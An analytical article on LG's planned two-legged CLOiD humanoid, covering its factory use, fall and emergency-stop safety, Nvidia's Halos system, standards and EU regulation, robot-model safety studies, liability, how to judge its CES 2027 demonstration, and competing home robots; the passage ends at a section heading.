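People who favor human-shaped robots often reply that workplaces are built for people, so a robot with a similar body can use the same aisles, racks and tools. Jeong told the forum that the world is already being rebuilt to suit machines, citing warehouses and factories designed around robots from the start. The Clarksville factory supports his point, with QR codes on the floor for its vehicles and, as Scimeca saw, cargo elevators and conveyors that spare people some of the carrying.

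Legs also seem to have added little at BMW. Figure AI estimated that its robots walked more than 200 miles there, which is about 11 meters for each of the 30,000 cycles. A wheeled robot could have covered the same distance unless there were steps or obstacles in the way.

Arms and hands are a better reason to give a robot a human shape. BMW Group said Figure 02 can do two-handed tasks that require complex grasping, and each of its hands has 16 degrees of freedom. Two hands help with a wide panel that would bend or swing if the robot held it by one edge. Five fingers also make it easier for a robot to learn from videos of people, as in *EgoScale*.

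A human-shaped robot might also do several jobs. If a plant has four jobs that each take two hours of an eight-hour shift, four specialized robots at 65 million won each would cost 260 million won and stand idle three-quarters of the time. One CLOiD that could do all four jobs would save LG money at any price below 260 million won, ignoring maintenance and training. For a single job that lasts all day, the alternative to CLOiD would be one specialized robot at 65 million won.

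Panel carrying looks like the second case, since the line needs panels whenever it runs. A mobile robot with an interchangeable gripper could also do several of the shorter jobs without a human shape. *LG, 공장용 로봇 '플랫폼화'* (2026) reported in September that LG was developing a common hardware platform for industrial robots, going beyond its separate vehicles and arms. LG might then build robots for different tasks from shared parts, which would weaken the cost argument for a humanoid.

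Faster setup would further reduce LG's need for a robot that can do everything, because it could quickly adapt a simple one instead. LG can turn camera footage of a workplace into a 3D model in about an hour and test a robot's movements in the model first. Automation projects used to take months, and Jeong wants a robot doing real work within a week.

LG still has a reason to test CLOiD in Clarksville even if a simpler robot would do the job better. It wants to sell humanoids for homes around 2030, according to 황, and what it learns in the factory about CLOiD's hands, cameras and breakdowns should help with that. This wouldn't give another manufacturer a reason to buy the robot.

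LG's mobile robot with an arm can already collect bags of waste, and LG is preparing CLOiD to pick up bags too. If LG gave both robots the same bags for a week and published their interventions per hour and total cost, other manufacturers could see what they would gain from a human shape.

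## Making the robot safe around people

When something goes wrong with an ordinary industrial robot, a worker presses the emergency stop and the motors lose power. Brakes hold the arm still, and bolts hold the base to the floor. The wheeled CLOiD can probably stop in much the same way. A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, so LG can't rely on switching it off to keep people safe.

### Falls and emergency stops

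Suppose LG's two-legged robot weighs 60 kg and its center of mass is 0.8 m above the floor. The energy it can release in a fall is mass times gravity times height:

60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

A 10 kg sack of rice dropped from 4.8 meters has the same energy as the falling robot. (The robot's energy is actually a little lower, because its center of mass is still perhaps 10 cm off the floor when it is lying down.) If the robot were 1.6 m tall and toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 25 km/h.

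Limits for contact between robots and people are usually given as forces rather than energies. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 newtons in its simulations as a stand-in for the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people. It counted 400 newtons as severe, following the specification, which allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in steady pressure. Dividing a fall's energy by the distance over which the robot comes to a stop gives an average force that can be compared with these figures.

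| Share of the energy that hits a person | Stopping distance | Average force |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 cm | 9,400 newtons |
| One tenth | 5 cm | 940 newtons |
| All of it | 1.2 m | About 390 newtons |

The first row is a worst case, since the floor would normally absorb much of the energy. But even a tenth of that energy produces more than twice the severe level, and a robot can't carry 1.2 meters of padding.

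Engineers usually bring the robot to rest before cutting the power, which is called a category 1 stop. Agility Robotics first used a safety controller outside its robot Digit, and Digit fell whenever communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. The motors keep their power until the robot has stopped safely, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

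A category 1 stop needs a working battery, working motors and a robot that can still regain its balance. If Digit were halfway through a stumble, a fixed stopping routine might make the fall worse. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a controller that estimates whether the robot can still stop safely and, if it can't, switches to damping. The motors then resist movement without aiming for any position, so the robot sinks to the floor instead of dropping, although it may still land on someone. Airbags might soften the blow for a person underneath, although IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags could protect humanoid robots from catastrophic falls* discusses them as protection for the robot.

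Keeping people at a distance takes a lot of space. The manual for RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, tells users to allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground (Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*). Suppose LG's robot also needs 1 m, takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and another second to stop, and can fall 1.6 m in any direction. If the person walks toward it at 1.6 meters a second, the robot has to start reacting at a distance of:

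1.6 × 1.2 + 1 + 1.6 ≈ 4.5 meters

A factory can mark off that much floor, but the robot would then have to stop whenever a worker came to collect a part. A humanoid also has to touch things to be useful, whereas ordinary mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, as the roboticist Melonee Wise points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

### What Halos for Robotics contains

LG plans to use Halos for Robotics, which Nvidia introduced in June. It has several layers, and each leaves some work to the robot's maker.

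| Layer | What Nvidia offers | What LG would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | IGX Thor, a computer with a separate safety processor | Build motors, brakes and joints that can carry out a safe stop |
| Sensor connection | Holoscan Sensor Bridge, with encryption and error checks | Choose the sensors and cover the blind spots |
| Operating software | Halos Core, which keeps safety programs apart from AI programs | Write the safety program and set its limits |
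| Outside sensors | Open-source software for cameras around a worksite | Install the cameras and define the danger zones |
| Simulation | Artificial camera streams from Isaac Sim | Choose the situations to test |
| Inspection | A laboratory that checks how a maker has fitted the parts together | Obtain final certification from another organization |

The separate safety processor has its own power, clock and connections, according to NVIDIA. If GR00T commanded an arm to move at 1 meter a second while someone was standing next to it, a program on the safety processor could limit the arm to 25 cm a second, regardless of the reason for the faster speed. The program would also keep working if the main processor froze.

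NVIDIA describes the safety processor as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest safety integrity level in the standard IEC 61508. For a safety function that runs continuously, SIL 3 means less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. One robot working 4,000 hours a year would take 2,500 years to run that long, but a fleet of 1,000 would take two and a half years. The rating covers only failures of the safety function, not other hazards such as a robot slipping on a wet floor and falling while its processors work correctly.

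The outside camera system uses four programs. The first detects and tracks people and vehicles. The second checks whether the pictures are still reliable, for example when steam covers a lens or the lights go out. The third combines reports from several cameras and discards any reports that arrive late. The fourth runs on the safety processor and slows or stops the robot.

NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift in a truck trailer, where the forklift's own sensors wrongly register the walls as obstacles. If the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the software temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. The software switches the protection back on when a person enters or the camera image deteriorates. This arrangement depends on the forklift having good onboard protection to return to, and LG's robot would need the same.

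LG announced its robot with Jetson Thor and Halos, but Nvidia's documents describe Halos for Robotics as running on IGX Thor, and the mismatch is unexplained. IGX Thor has the same peak computing power and memory as the larger version of Jetson Thor, so LG could use it instead or add it as a second computer. Without IGX Thor or an equivalent, LG's version of Halos could include much less than Nvidia's full list.

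NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* is inconsistent about certification, calling the hardware "certifiable" in one place and "certified" in another, and it refers readers to the certificates for their scope. In June the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and the software for readiness, and Halos Core was in early access. Nvidia runs the inspection laboratory and also sells the parts inspected there, so outside checks matter. An American accreditation body has approved the laboratory, and outside organizations issue the final certificates.

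NVIDIA (2026) calls Halos the industry's "first full-stack" safety system for robotics, but whether that is true depends on what "full-stack" includes. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper* describes a three-part system for humanoids from the German company Synapticon that limits speed and torque in every motor drive, detects people in 3D and uses AI models to assess the scene. Halos goes further in computing and inspection, but Synapticon's protection extends to the joints, where a fall has to be prevented. Nvidia may be the first to sell its particular combination. For LG, the more useful precedent is Agility, which is building IGX Thor and Halos Core into Digit's system for detecting people.

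### Standards and the Machinery Regulation

No finished international standard covers a two-legged robot in a factory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two standards that come close and is working on a third.

| Rules | What they cover | Status | Main gap for LG's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised in 2025 | Risks from moving around |
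| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition in use, replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 | Factory work |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes, and it is unfinished |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Detailed AI requirements still to come |

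The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements and robot classes with their own test methods, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. But the ISO proposal for the new standard noted that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Neither standard therefore fully covers a robot that walks around a factory.

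ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. ISO says it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard is due around mid-2028. It will apply only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It won't apply to robots whose travel a person controls entirely by remote. A second part will cover installing the robots at a particular site.

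The new edition of the home robot standard, ISO 13482, is further along, but progress has been slow. Its final draft was registered in July 2025, and it was still unpublished in June 2026. LG can use the existing edition for a home robot. However, a two-legged robot has to balance actively, and a family would use it without training. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that current standards overlook both issues.

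European law will change before these standards are complete. Machinery that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). LG's January presentation in Las Vegas wasn't a European sale, so the new regulation would apply to the robot only if LG sold it in Europe on or after that date.

The EU is also moving its main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, and the move is due by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The requirements cover AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people. If LG kept all safety functions outside GR00T, they might apply to the person detector but not to GR00T. A regulator could disagree if the robot's overall safety turned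 out to depend on GR00T's output.

The regulation's cybersecurity rules require protection against accidental or deliberate changes to safety software, but in January 2026 an industry group published a request to postpone them (CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026)). According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives want the rules to start on 11 December 2027, together with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to 27 July, includes no such delay, so LG should plan for the rules to apply in January 2027.

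### When the learned model is the hazard

A robot can stay within its motor limits and still do something dangerous if its model outputs the wrong action. GR00T N1.7 always produces an action chunk, even in a scene unlike anything in its training, and the basic method has no separate output to signal uncertainty. Halos can flag unfamiliar camera images, but the monitor Nvidia describes checks the outside cameras' detection software, not GR00T.

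Fan and colleagues measured how often such models finish a task unsafely. They replayed simulated runs and checked for eight types of problem, including contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a nearby object by more than 5 mm and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. They applied each check only where it made sense, so a robot that had to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack didn't lose points for tilting it.

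| Model and test | Task success | Runs without a violation | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, tabletop tasks | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| GR00T N1.6, tabletop tasks | 97.1% | 78.4% | 21% |
| GR00T N1.5, kitchen tasks | 47.2% | 40.7% | 56% |

In the simulations, the newer N1.7 was less safe than N1.6. With 800 runs per model, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to differences in post-training. "Unsafe" covers everything from nudging a salt shaker to hitting a cupboard hard. The simulations included no people, and their contact forces are imprecise. On a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

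Excessive forces typically lasted no more than 200 milliseconds, and much of the impact would therefore be over before N1.7 had calculated its next movements. LG would have to limit force in the joints and their controllers, though better training can still help. When Fan and colleagues trained another model, π0.5, to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%.

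Force limits don't help when a gentle movement is dangerous, such as handing a knife to a baby. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with pairs of tasks, one harmless and one hazardous, that needed nearly the same movement. They trained π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, only on harmless examples and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby.

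| Training | Harmless tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| With added examples of refusing | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Before the added training, the robot completed the hazardous baby task in 82 of 100 trials. Afterward it completed only 2 hazardous tasks in 500 trials across all five types, and it still did almost as much useful work. But the team generated the refusal examples from the same kinds of scene it used for testing, so the result doesn't show how the robot would handle a hazard nobody had thought of. In simulation, most remaining failures came from pairs that looked alike.

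Counting only completed tasks also makes a clumsy robot look careful. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the hazardous tasks but reached the point just before completion in 61%. In some of the unfinished tasks, the robot avoided an accident because it dropped an object.

Chen and colleagues also had a separate vision-language model check each task before the robot acted. The model caught 93% of the hazards to people but stopped 22% of the harmless tasks in that category, and it missed every hazard to property. *SafeCasa* (2026) also found that detecting physical danger reliably is still difficult, even for models trained to do it.

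Neither experiment on refusals used GR00T. N1.7 might be harder to train to refuse, since a model that tends to ignore changes in its instructions may also miss the words that make a task dangerous. LG would need to test refusals on CLOiD itself, with familiar objects combined in new and dangerous ways.

### Children, hot pans and cameras at home

A factory can train its workers, paint lines on the floor and keep visitors out, but in a home a toddler will walk up to the robot and hold on to its leg. The 4.5 meters from the earlier example is wider than many kitchens, so a home robot would have to move slowly and lightly enough to touch people safely. It could still fall on someone. Low weight would help more than software here, because a 30 kg robot would release half as much energy in a fall as a 60 kg robot of the same height and proportions. LG's original reasons for choosing wheels still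 apply.

A laundry basket the robot is carrying may block its head camera's view of a small pet, such as a cat asleep on a rug. To avoid stepping on the pet, the robot would need sensors near its feet and the ability to stop mid-step without losing its balance.

It isn't obvious what an emergency stop should do when the robot is holding a hot pan. The hand may drop the pan if it loses power, but if it holds its position, the pan may stay over the flame or above someone's arm. The safest response might be to finish setting the pan down, which requires the robot to keep moving after someone has pressed the emergency stop. Fan and colleagues didn't test for burns or spills, and their limit on tilting is only a rough substitute. Until LG solves this, it could keep the robot away from the stove.

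The robot also carries cameras into bedrooms and bathrooms. A model running on the robot's own computer can process the pictures there, but the robot has to send them elsewhere if it relies on a general model in a data center or a remote operator who takes over when it gets stuck. Recordings of failures are also the ones LG would most want for training. Owners should be able to refuse that use without losing the robot's basic functions. The pictures will also include guests who never agreed to be recorded.

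An intruder who took over a humanoid could move it as well as watch people through its cameras. Encryption in the Holoscan Sensor Bridge protects data between the sensors and the computer, but it doesn't protect an owner's account that has a weak password. LG could reduce the danger by making the speed and force limits impossible to change over the internet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity and standards.

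### Who would be liable for an injury

The Next Web called humanoids sharing floor space with people a liability question the industry "has never answered". The law does have answers for simple cases, though it is less clear about others. For example, if a badly made knee breaks and the robot falls on its owner, the claim would normally go to the manufacturer, LG, which could then try to recover money from a supplier.

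| Cause of the injury | Who might be liable | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a reasonable instruction | LG, possibly Nvidia | Whether a rare mistake by a learned model is a defect |
| The owner gives a dangerous instruction | Owner, LG or both | Which instructions a robot should be able to refuse |
| A remote operator moves the robot | The operator's employer, possibly LG | Whether the person or the software was in control |
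| An intruder exploits an old security flaw | The intruder, LG or the owner | How long LG must provide updates, and who must install them |

In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. Nvidia gives GR00T away but sells the computers that run it, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption applies. LG would have a hard time claiming the exemption, because a company that builds free software into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

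In the United States, a factory worker hurt on the job usually receives workers' compensation and can't sue the employer, but can often sue the company that made the machine. In Tennessee, LG is both the employer and the robot's maker, so a worker's options might depend on which LG company employs them and which one built the robot.

Missing standards don't excuse a manufacturer either. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises makers of machinery with AI to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology, even before official standards for the new EU rules exist. Published experiments could therefore matter in court. Chen and colleagues used added training to reduce hazardous actions from 39.6% to 0.4%, so a company that sold a home robot without anything similar would have to explain why.

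The injured person would also need evidence of what the robot did. N1.7 produces no written plan, so a useful record would have to include the camera images, the instruction, the model's commands and any action by the safety controller. LG would hold most of that data, and keeping it for an accident investigation conflicts with deleting household video quickly to protect privacy. One compromise is to keep a continuously overwritten recording of the last minute on the robot and save it only after a fall, a hard contact or an emergency stop.

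## Judging the January demonstration and what follows it

LG Electronics will present the two-legged CLOiD at 8 a.m. on 5 January 2027 (1 a.m. on 6 January in Seoul) at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center in Las Vegas. Chief executive Lyu Jae-cheol will speak to about 1,000 journalists and business partners. LG will stream the event on its website, YouTube and X, then exhibit the newly introduced products at the Las Vegas Convention Center from 6 to 9 January, according to Gangwar.

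The invitation shows CLOiD walking into a living space on two legs, and LG has also released a short teaser video. LG has disclosed no performance figures, functions or sales schedule (The Korea Daily, *LG humanoid robot CLOiD*, 2026). Neither the picture nor the video is evidence that the robot can walk, since a designer can make both on a computer. LG has promised a "First Reveal" but hasn't promised that the robot will do a chore, so a demonstration of only walking and waving would still keep that promise.

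The four days at the booth may be more informative than the stage event because visitors can watch the robot do the same job over and over, rather than once in a well-rehearsed demonstration.

### What the wheeled CLOiD did in January 2026

CLOiD first appeared at the same venue a year earlier. It rolled on stage, waved with both hands and took a wet towel from Brandt Varner, a vice president of sales at LG. It then put the towel in a washing machine, slowly, as Roth reported for The Verge. The whole process took nearly 30 seconds, according to the account quoted in *LG's CLOiD robot can load the washer for you, slowly*. The robot returned later to bring another presenter a bottle of water. heise's *LG household robot CLOiD to cook and wash in the future* also called the robot very slow, but noted that it succeeded.

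Folding towels at the booth went worse. Spoonauer, in *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026*, described three attempts:

1. CLOiD spread a towel on the table, folded it in half and then in thirds, and put it down in a crumpled heap. An LG employee stepped in to straighten it and move it closer to the robot.
2. The next towel took a minute and didn't come out straight.
3. The robot folded the last towel in half, then lowered its hands to its sides and stopped. Spoonauer couldn't tell whether it was confused or low on power.

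Hunker's *Laundry-Folding Robot Steals The Spotlight With Groundbreaking CES Debut* was more favorable, describing crowds watching CLOiD fold a basket of white towels "slowly but surely". Both accounts may be accurate, because the robot folded many towels that week and visitors could have seen good or bad runs.

Most reporters commented on the speed, but in a home it may be the smaller problem. At 30 seconds each, loading 30 items takes 15 minutes, and folding them at a minute each takes half an hour. An owner who is at work or asleep wouldn't mind. The owner would mind coming home to a robot that had stopped at the third towel. To have a 90% chance of folding all 30 items without help, the robot would need a success rate on each item of:

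0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.9965

That is about one failure in 285 items. CLOiD needed help, or gave up, twice in the three attempts Spoonauer saw.

### Finding out who controls the robot

In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus humanoid folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's hand. Musk then wrote that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. It emerged that people had been helping them remotely, and one robot told a guest so when asked. The October event is closer to what LG is planning, and it shows that a robot can perform live, a meter from the audience, without acting on its own.

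Companies can use remote control honestly in a demonstration. When Boston Dynamics introduced its new Atlas at CES in January 2026, it disclosed that an engineer was steering the robot from nearby. A teleoperated demonstration is also good evidence of what the robot's body can do. If a person can fold a towel through CLOiD's hands, the hands are good enough for the job and the remaining problem is the model. A better model won't help much if even a skilled operator can't fold the towel.

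Between full remote control and full autonomy there are several arrangements that look alike from a seat in the hall.

| What happens when the presenter asks for the towel | What a success would show |
|---|---|
| An operator moves the arms | The hands and arms can do the job |
| An operator starts a recorded movement | The robot can repeat a movement accurately |
| An operator picks the task, and the model controls the arms | The model has learned that task |
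| The robot interprets the request and does the rest | The model can also choose the task |

Walking is a separate question, because an operator often steers a two-legged robot with a joystick while a learned policy keeps it balanced. The robot then balances autonomously, but a person chooses where it goes. LG could therefore truthfully describe its robot as walking by itself even if someone offstage was steering it.

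The simplest check is to ask LG what controls the arms, the legs and the voice, which it can answer in a sentence. A vague reply, such as "AI-powered", would leave all four rows of the table possible. On stage, the best sign would be the robot following a request that the presenter changes at the last moment, from the white towel to the blue one. That would rule out a recorded movement, and it would be an impressive result for GR00T N1.7, which tends to ignore changed instructions. LG's answer would still matter, because a quick human operator could also respond to the change.

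### Cuts, speed and the number of attempts

LG can't speed up a live performance, but it can switch to a prepared video partway through, and many people will see only clips afterward. A cut between the robot reaching for the towel and holding it may hide a dropped towel or a person placing the towel in its hand. An unbroken shot of the whole task, with a person moving at normal speed in the background, is much better evidence.

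Anything that falls gives away the speed of a video. An object takes a fixed time to drop from a given height h:

time = √(2h ÷ 9.8)

From a table 75 cm high, this is 0.39 seconds, or about 12 frames of a video with 30 frames a second. If a sock reaches the floor in six frames, the video is running at double speed. (The sock should be balled up, because air slows a loose one.)

A good video may also be the best of many. Suppose the robot succeeds 30% of the time and the crew films ten attempts. The chance of getting at least one success to publish is:

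1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

We would thus expect a single perfect clip even from a robot that fails most of the time. LG could remove the doubt by reporting the number of attempts or by publishing an uncut hour of footage from the Data Factory.

LG gets only one attempt on stage, so it can't select the best one, but it can rehearse until the task is easy. A booth visitor who watches CLOiD handle 20 towels and writes down each failure will know more about the robot than any reporter did in 2026, though 20 attempts are far too few for a factory manager to rely on.

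### New objects and mistakes

A robot can fold a towel by replaying recorded movements if the towel always lies in the same place. Moving the towel's basket 20 cm would test for this, because a recording would fail but a trained model should still work. Turning the basket, dimming the lights or crumpling the towel differently would be a harder test, and a visitor's scarf would be harder still, because the robot can't have been trained on it.

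If LG lets visitors choose the object, that alone will be a sign of confidence. If LG uses identical white towels again, a good performance would mean that CLOiD has learned to fold those towels. That would be real progress since 2026, but a family still wouldn't know whether the robot can fold a child's sweater.

Mistakes are the most useful part of a demonstration, though companies most want to avoid them. If a robot's fingers miss the towel, it needs feedback to detect that its hand is empty and try again; otherwise it will continue the folding motions without the towel. In 2026 an employee corrected the towel, so visitors couldn't tell whether CLOiD would have recovered by itself. LG could test this by having a presenter pull the towel off the table halfway through a fold. If CLOiD picked it up and started again without help, that would be stronger evidence than ten smooth folds.

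A robot also does well when it stops and asks for help, because this is safer than continuing to push and lets the owner decide what to do next.

### Walking with a load, and for how long

Many humanoids can walk across a stage, and many can handle objects while standing still. Doing both at once is the main reason to give a home robot legs, but it is harder because the load changes the robot's balance and both arms are too busy to swing and steady it.

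Suppose a 60 kg robot holds a 5 kg laundry basket 40 cm in front of its center of mass. The combined center of mass moves forward by:

(5 × 0.4) ÷ (60 + 5) ≈ 0.03 meters, or 3 cm

If the toes reach 12 cm ahead of the ankle, the basket uses up a quarter of the distance within which the robot can steady itself without stepping. The robot has to lean back to compensate, and lean forward again when it sets the basket down.

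A good demonstration would have CLOiD pick up a full basket, carry it through a doorway with a raised threshold and put it down in another room. The wheeled version already carried a towel and a bottle across a flat stage, so repeating that trip on two legs would show little that wheels can't do. It also matters whether a rope or frame holds the robot from above. Developers have good reasons to use these in testing, but a robot that hangs from one hasn't shown that it can keep its balance.

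Running time matters because problems with heat and battery charge may not show up in five minutes. Visitors to the booth can note when the robot rests, when someone swaps its battery and whether the same robot is working at noon and at 4 p.m. LG may rotate several robots, which is sensible at a trade show but hides how long each can run. Given the arms' earlier trouble with heat, an hour of continuous work without anyone touching the robot would be a good result.

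Applied to the 2026 demonstrations, the same questions give a baseline for judging the new robot.

| | Washing machine, on stage | Towels, at the booth |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the robot | Not stated | Not stated |
| Live | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts | One, successful | Three seen by Spoonauer, two poor folds and one abandoned |
| Objects | One towel, handed over by a presenter | Similar towels from one basket |
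| Mistakes | None to correct | An employee helped, and the robot later stopped |
| Moving with a load | Yes, on wheels | No |
| Running time | Two short appearances | Not stated |

### Samsung, Hyundai and Unitree

Samsung Electronics may also show new humanoids in Las Vegas. On 26 November it showed its board a prototype that could control its whole body and handle objects, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus* (2026). Samsung is developing a compact robot for complex tasks and a human-sized one that can exert more force, and an unnamed company official said it could show both at CES. The company is concentrating on hands for manufacturing work.

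In July, Samsung set up a robotics unit under co-chief executive Roh Tae-moon, and LG put development, supply chain and manufacturing into its Robotics Business Center (Liao, 2026, *LG Electronics creates robot business center to scale physical AI and robotics*). The reporting lines show that management at both companies takes robots seriously, but neither company has a two-legged humanoid on the market.

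Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has committed to more. In January 2026 it said it would use Atlas robots at its car plant in Georgia from 2028 and build a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year. These are also plans, but outsiders can check them against the stated place, year and number.

Unitree, a Chinese company, is ahead of all three in sales. It reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and The Next Web wrote in August that Unitree had been outselling Tesla. Its G1 went on sale in 2024 at $16,000, and the smaller R1 followed in July 2025 at $5,900. Buyers have mostly been laboratories, schools and companies that put on shows, and the basic G1 comes without working fingers. Unitree has therefore shown that people will buy a cheap walking robot to study or program, but not that they will buy one to do housework.

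### Home robots already on offer

CLOiD wasn't the only laundry robot at CES 2026. Dezeen's *Ten gadgets that caught our attention at CES 2026* listed it alongside a DYNA Robotics robot that folded clothes just as slowly. A few companies have gone further and set prices for home robots.

Weave Robotics asks $7,999 for a robot that does one task, according to Sacra's *Appliance Incumbents Bundle Home Robots*. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a two-legged home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled it during every chore. 1X planned to offer customers the same help with tasks NEO hadn't learned, which would let a stranger see into their homes.

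| Robot | Price when orders opened | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 | Research, teaching, entertainment |
| Weave's robot | $7,999 | One household task |
| Unitree G1 | $16,000 | Research and development |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Housework, partly with remote help |
| CLOiD | None announced | Factories first, then homes |

If LG charged as much as 1X and the robot lasted five years, it would cost the owner about $77 a week before repairs and electricity. If it saved three hours of housework a week, that would be about $26 an hour, roughly what a human cleaner, who can also scrub a bathtub, charges in many American cities. If the owner spent one of those hours helping the robot, the cost would rise to $38 per hour saved. At that price, LG would have to sell mainly to people who don't want a stranger in the house or can't find anyone to hire.

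### Nvidia's reference humanoids

A reference humanoid is a complete robot design with a specified body, sensors, computer and software. Developers who use the same design can share recordings and code. They can also compare models more fairly, because if one laboratory's model outperforms another's, the difference can't come from a better robot hand.

In June 2026, Nvidia introduced a reference humanoid for academic laboratories, based on Unitree hardware. It extended the program to industry in October. The German company Agile Robots announced Agile ONE SN, which uses GR00T and Jetson Thor and is due to get Nvidia's Halos safety system later. The robot is due to become available in early 2027, around the time LG shows its own robot with the same three Nvidia products. Rojas noted that Nvidia supplies computing and software for others to build on and doesn't sell finished robots.

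This both helps and threatens a company building its own humanoid. LG's programmers could buy a reference robot and use it to develop planning software or test a new GR00T version while the mechanical engineers were still working on CLOiD's legs. They could also run the same tasks on both robots. If CLOiD did worse with the same model and the same number of training examples, LG would know to check its body, sensors or walking controller.

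The reference robots threaten LG's sales. A laboratory that buys Agile ONE SN gets a robot designed to work with Nvidia's software, while LG has to adapt CLOiD to that software itself and persuade customers that it has done so well. A competitor with no experience building legged robots can also start from a finished design. LG would then have to offer something the reference robots lack, such as better hands, a lower price or a repair service.

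LG could also profit from the program by selling parts. A reference design that used AXIUM actuators or LG Innotek cameras would bring orders from companies that copied it. Nvidia's June plan to develop reference robots with LG could create this opportunity, but neither company has announced a reference robot.

### The customers LG expects first

The invitation shows a living space, and The Korea Herald expects LG to keep presenting CLOiD as a home robot. But on its 28 October earnings call, LG told investors it would focus first on universities, the public sector and manufacturing, where it expects markets to form earliest, according to 이데일리's *2030년 홈 휴머노이드 시장 진출…글로벌 톱티어 목표* (2026). It wants to establish itself in factories and logistics and enter the home market in 2030. It later made similar remarks to analysts about early demand.

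Viewers in January may see CLOiD do housework, though LG doesn't plan to sell it for that purpose for another three years. Housework is more interesting to watch than carrying panels, and LG sells most of its products to households. But a smooth laundry demonstration would be of little use to the customers LG hopes to win first.

황 reported that LG is considering a research robot, along with hardware and software packages for particular industries. Researchers are easier to satisfy than families. They can tolerate a robot that falls over, and they want access to its software, good documentation and quick delivery of spare parts. But they can already buy from Unitree, which has low prices and a place in Nvidia's program. LG's best opportunity may be with laboratories that can't or don't want to buy a Chinese robot.

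The research hub in Santa Clara would put LG close to such customers and to engineers it might hire, but Nam's report of 1 December still described the hub's November opening as a plan.

Robots are also a small part of what LG has to offer investors. On the October call, it could point to a long-term contract to supply cooling for 5 gigawatts of data centers, according to 이 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] LG전자, AI 냉각 넘어 로봇까지…2030년 '홈 휴머노이드' 진출*, but only to a target year for humanoids.

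### Whether families will want one

The case for optimism rests mostly on LG's home appliance business. Sacra, a research site for investors, argues that LG can sell a robot as an addition to its connected washing machines and dryers, making it useful from the first day, whereas a start-up has to persuade people to buy a separate machine for one chore. This is plausible for laundry, but Sacra offers no survey or sales figures to support it, and a customer with an LG washing machine may have a dishwasher from another company.

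황 cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the robot market will grow from $132 billion in 2031 to $255 billion in 2035, or about 18% a year. The forecast covers all kinds of robots, including factory arms and warehouse vehicles, so it is almost no use for estimating the market for humanoids in homes.

The doubts come from people who have watched the robot. Spoonauer concluded that LG's "zero labor home" was still a long way off, and Gangwar wrote that it is unclear whether CLOiD will ever go on sale. *I watched LG’s new home robot CLOid do laundry* listed the chores LG has in mind, from making breakfast to patrolling the house. Visitors in 2026 saw only a few of them. These judgments don't cover what people would pay for a robot that worked.

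Millions of households have bought robot vacuums, which is the best evidence that people will accept a machine that moves around their home. But a vacuum costs a few hundred dollars, does one job and can't fall on anyone and hurt them. CLOiD so far has trouble with towels, and a humanoid at $20,000 would have to take over many chores to justify the higher price.

### From a debut to a product

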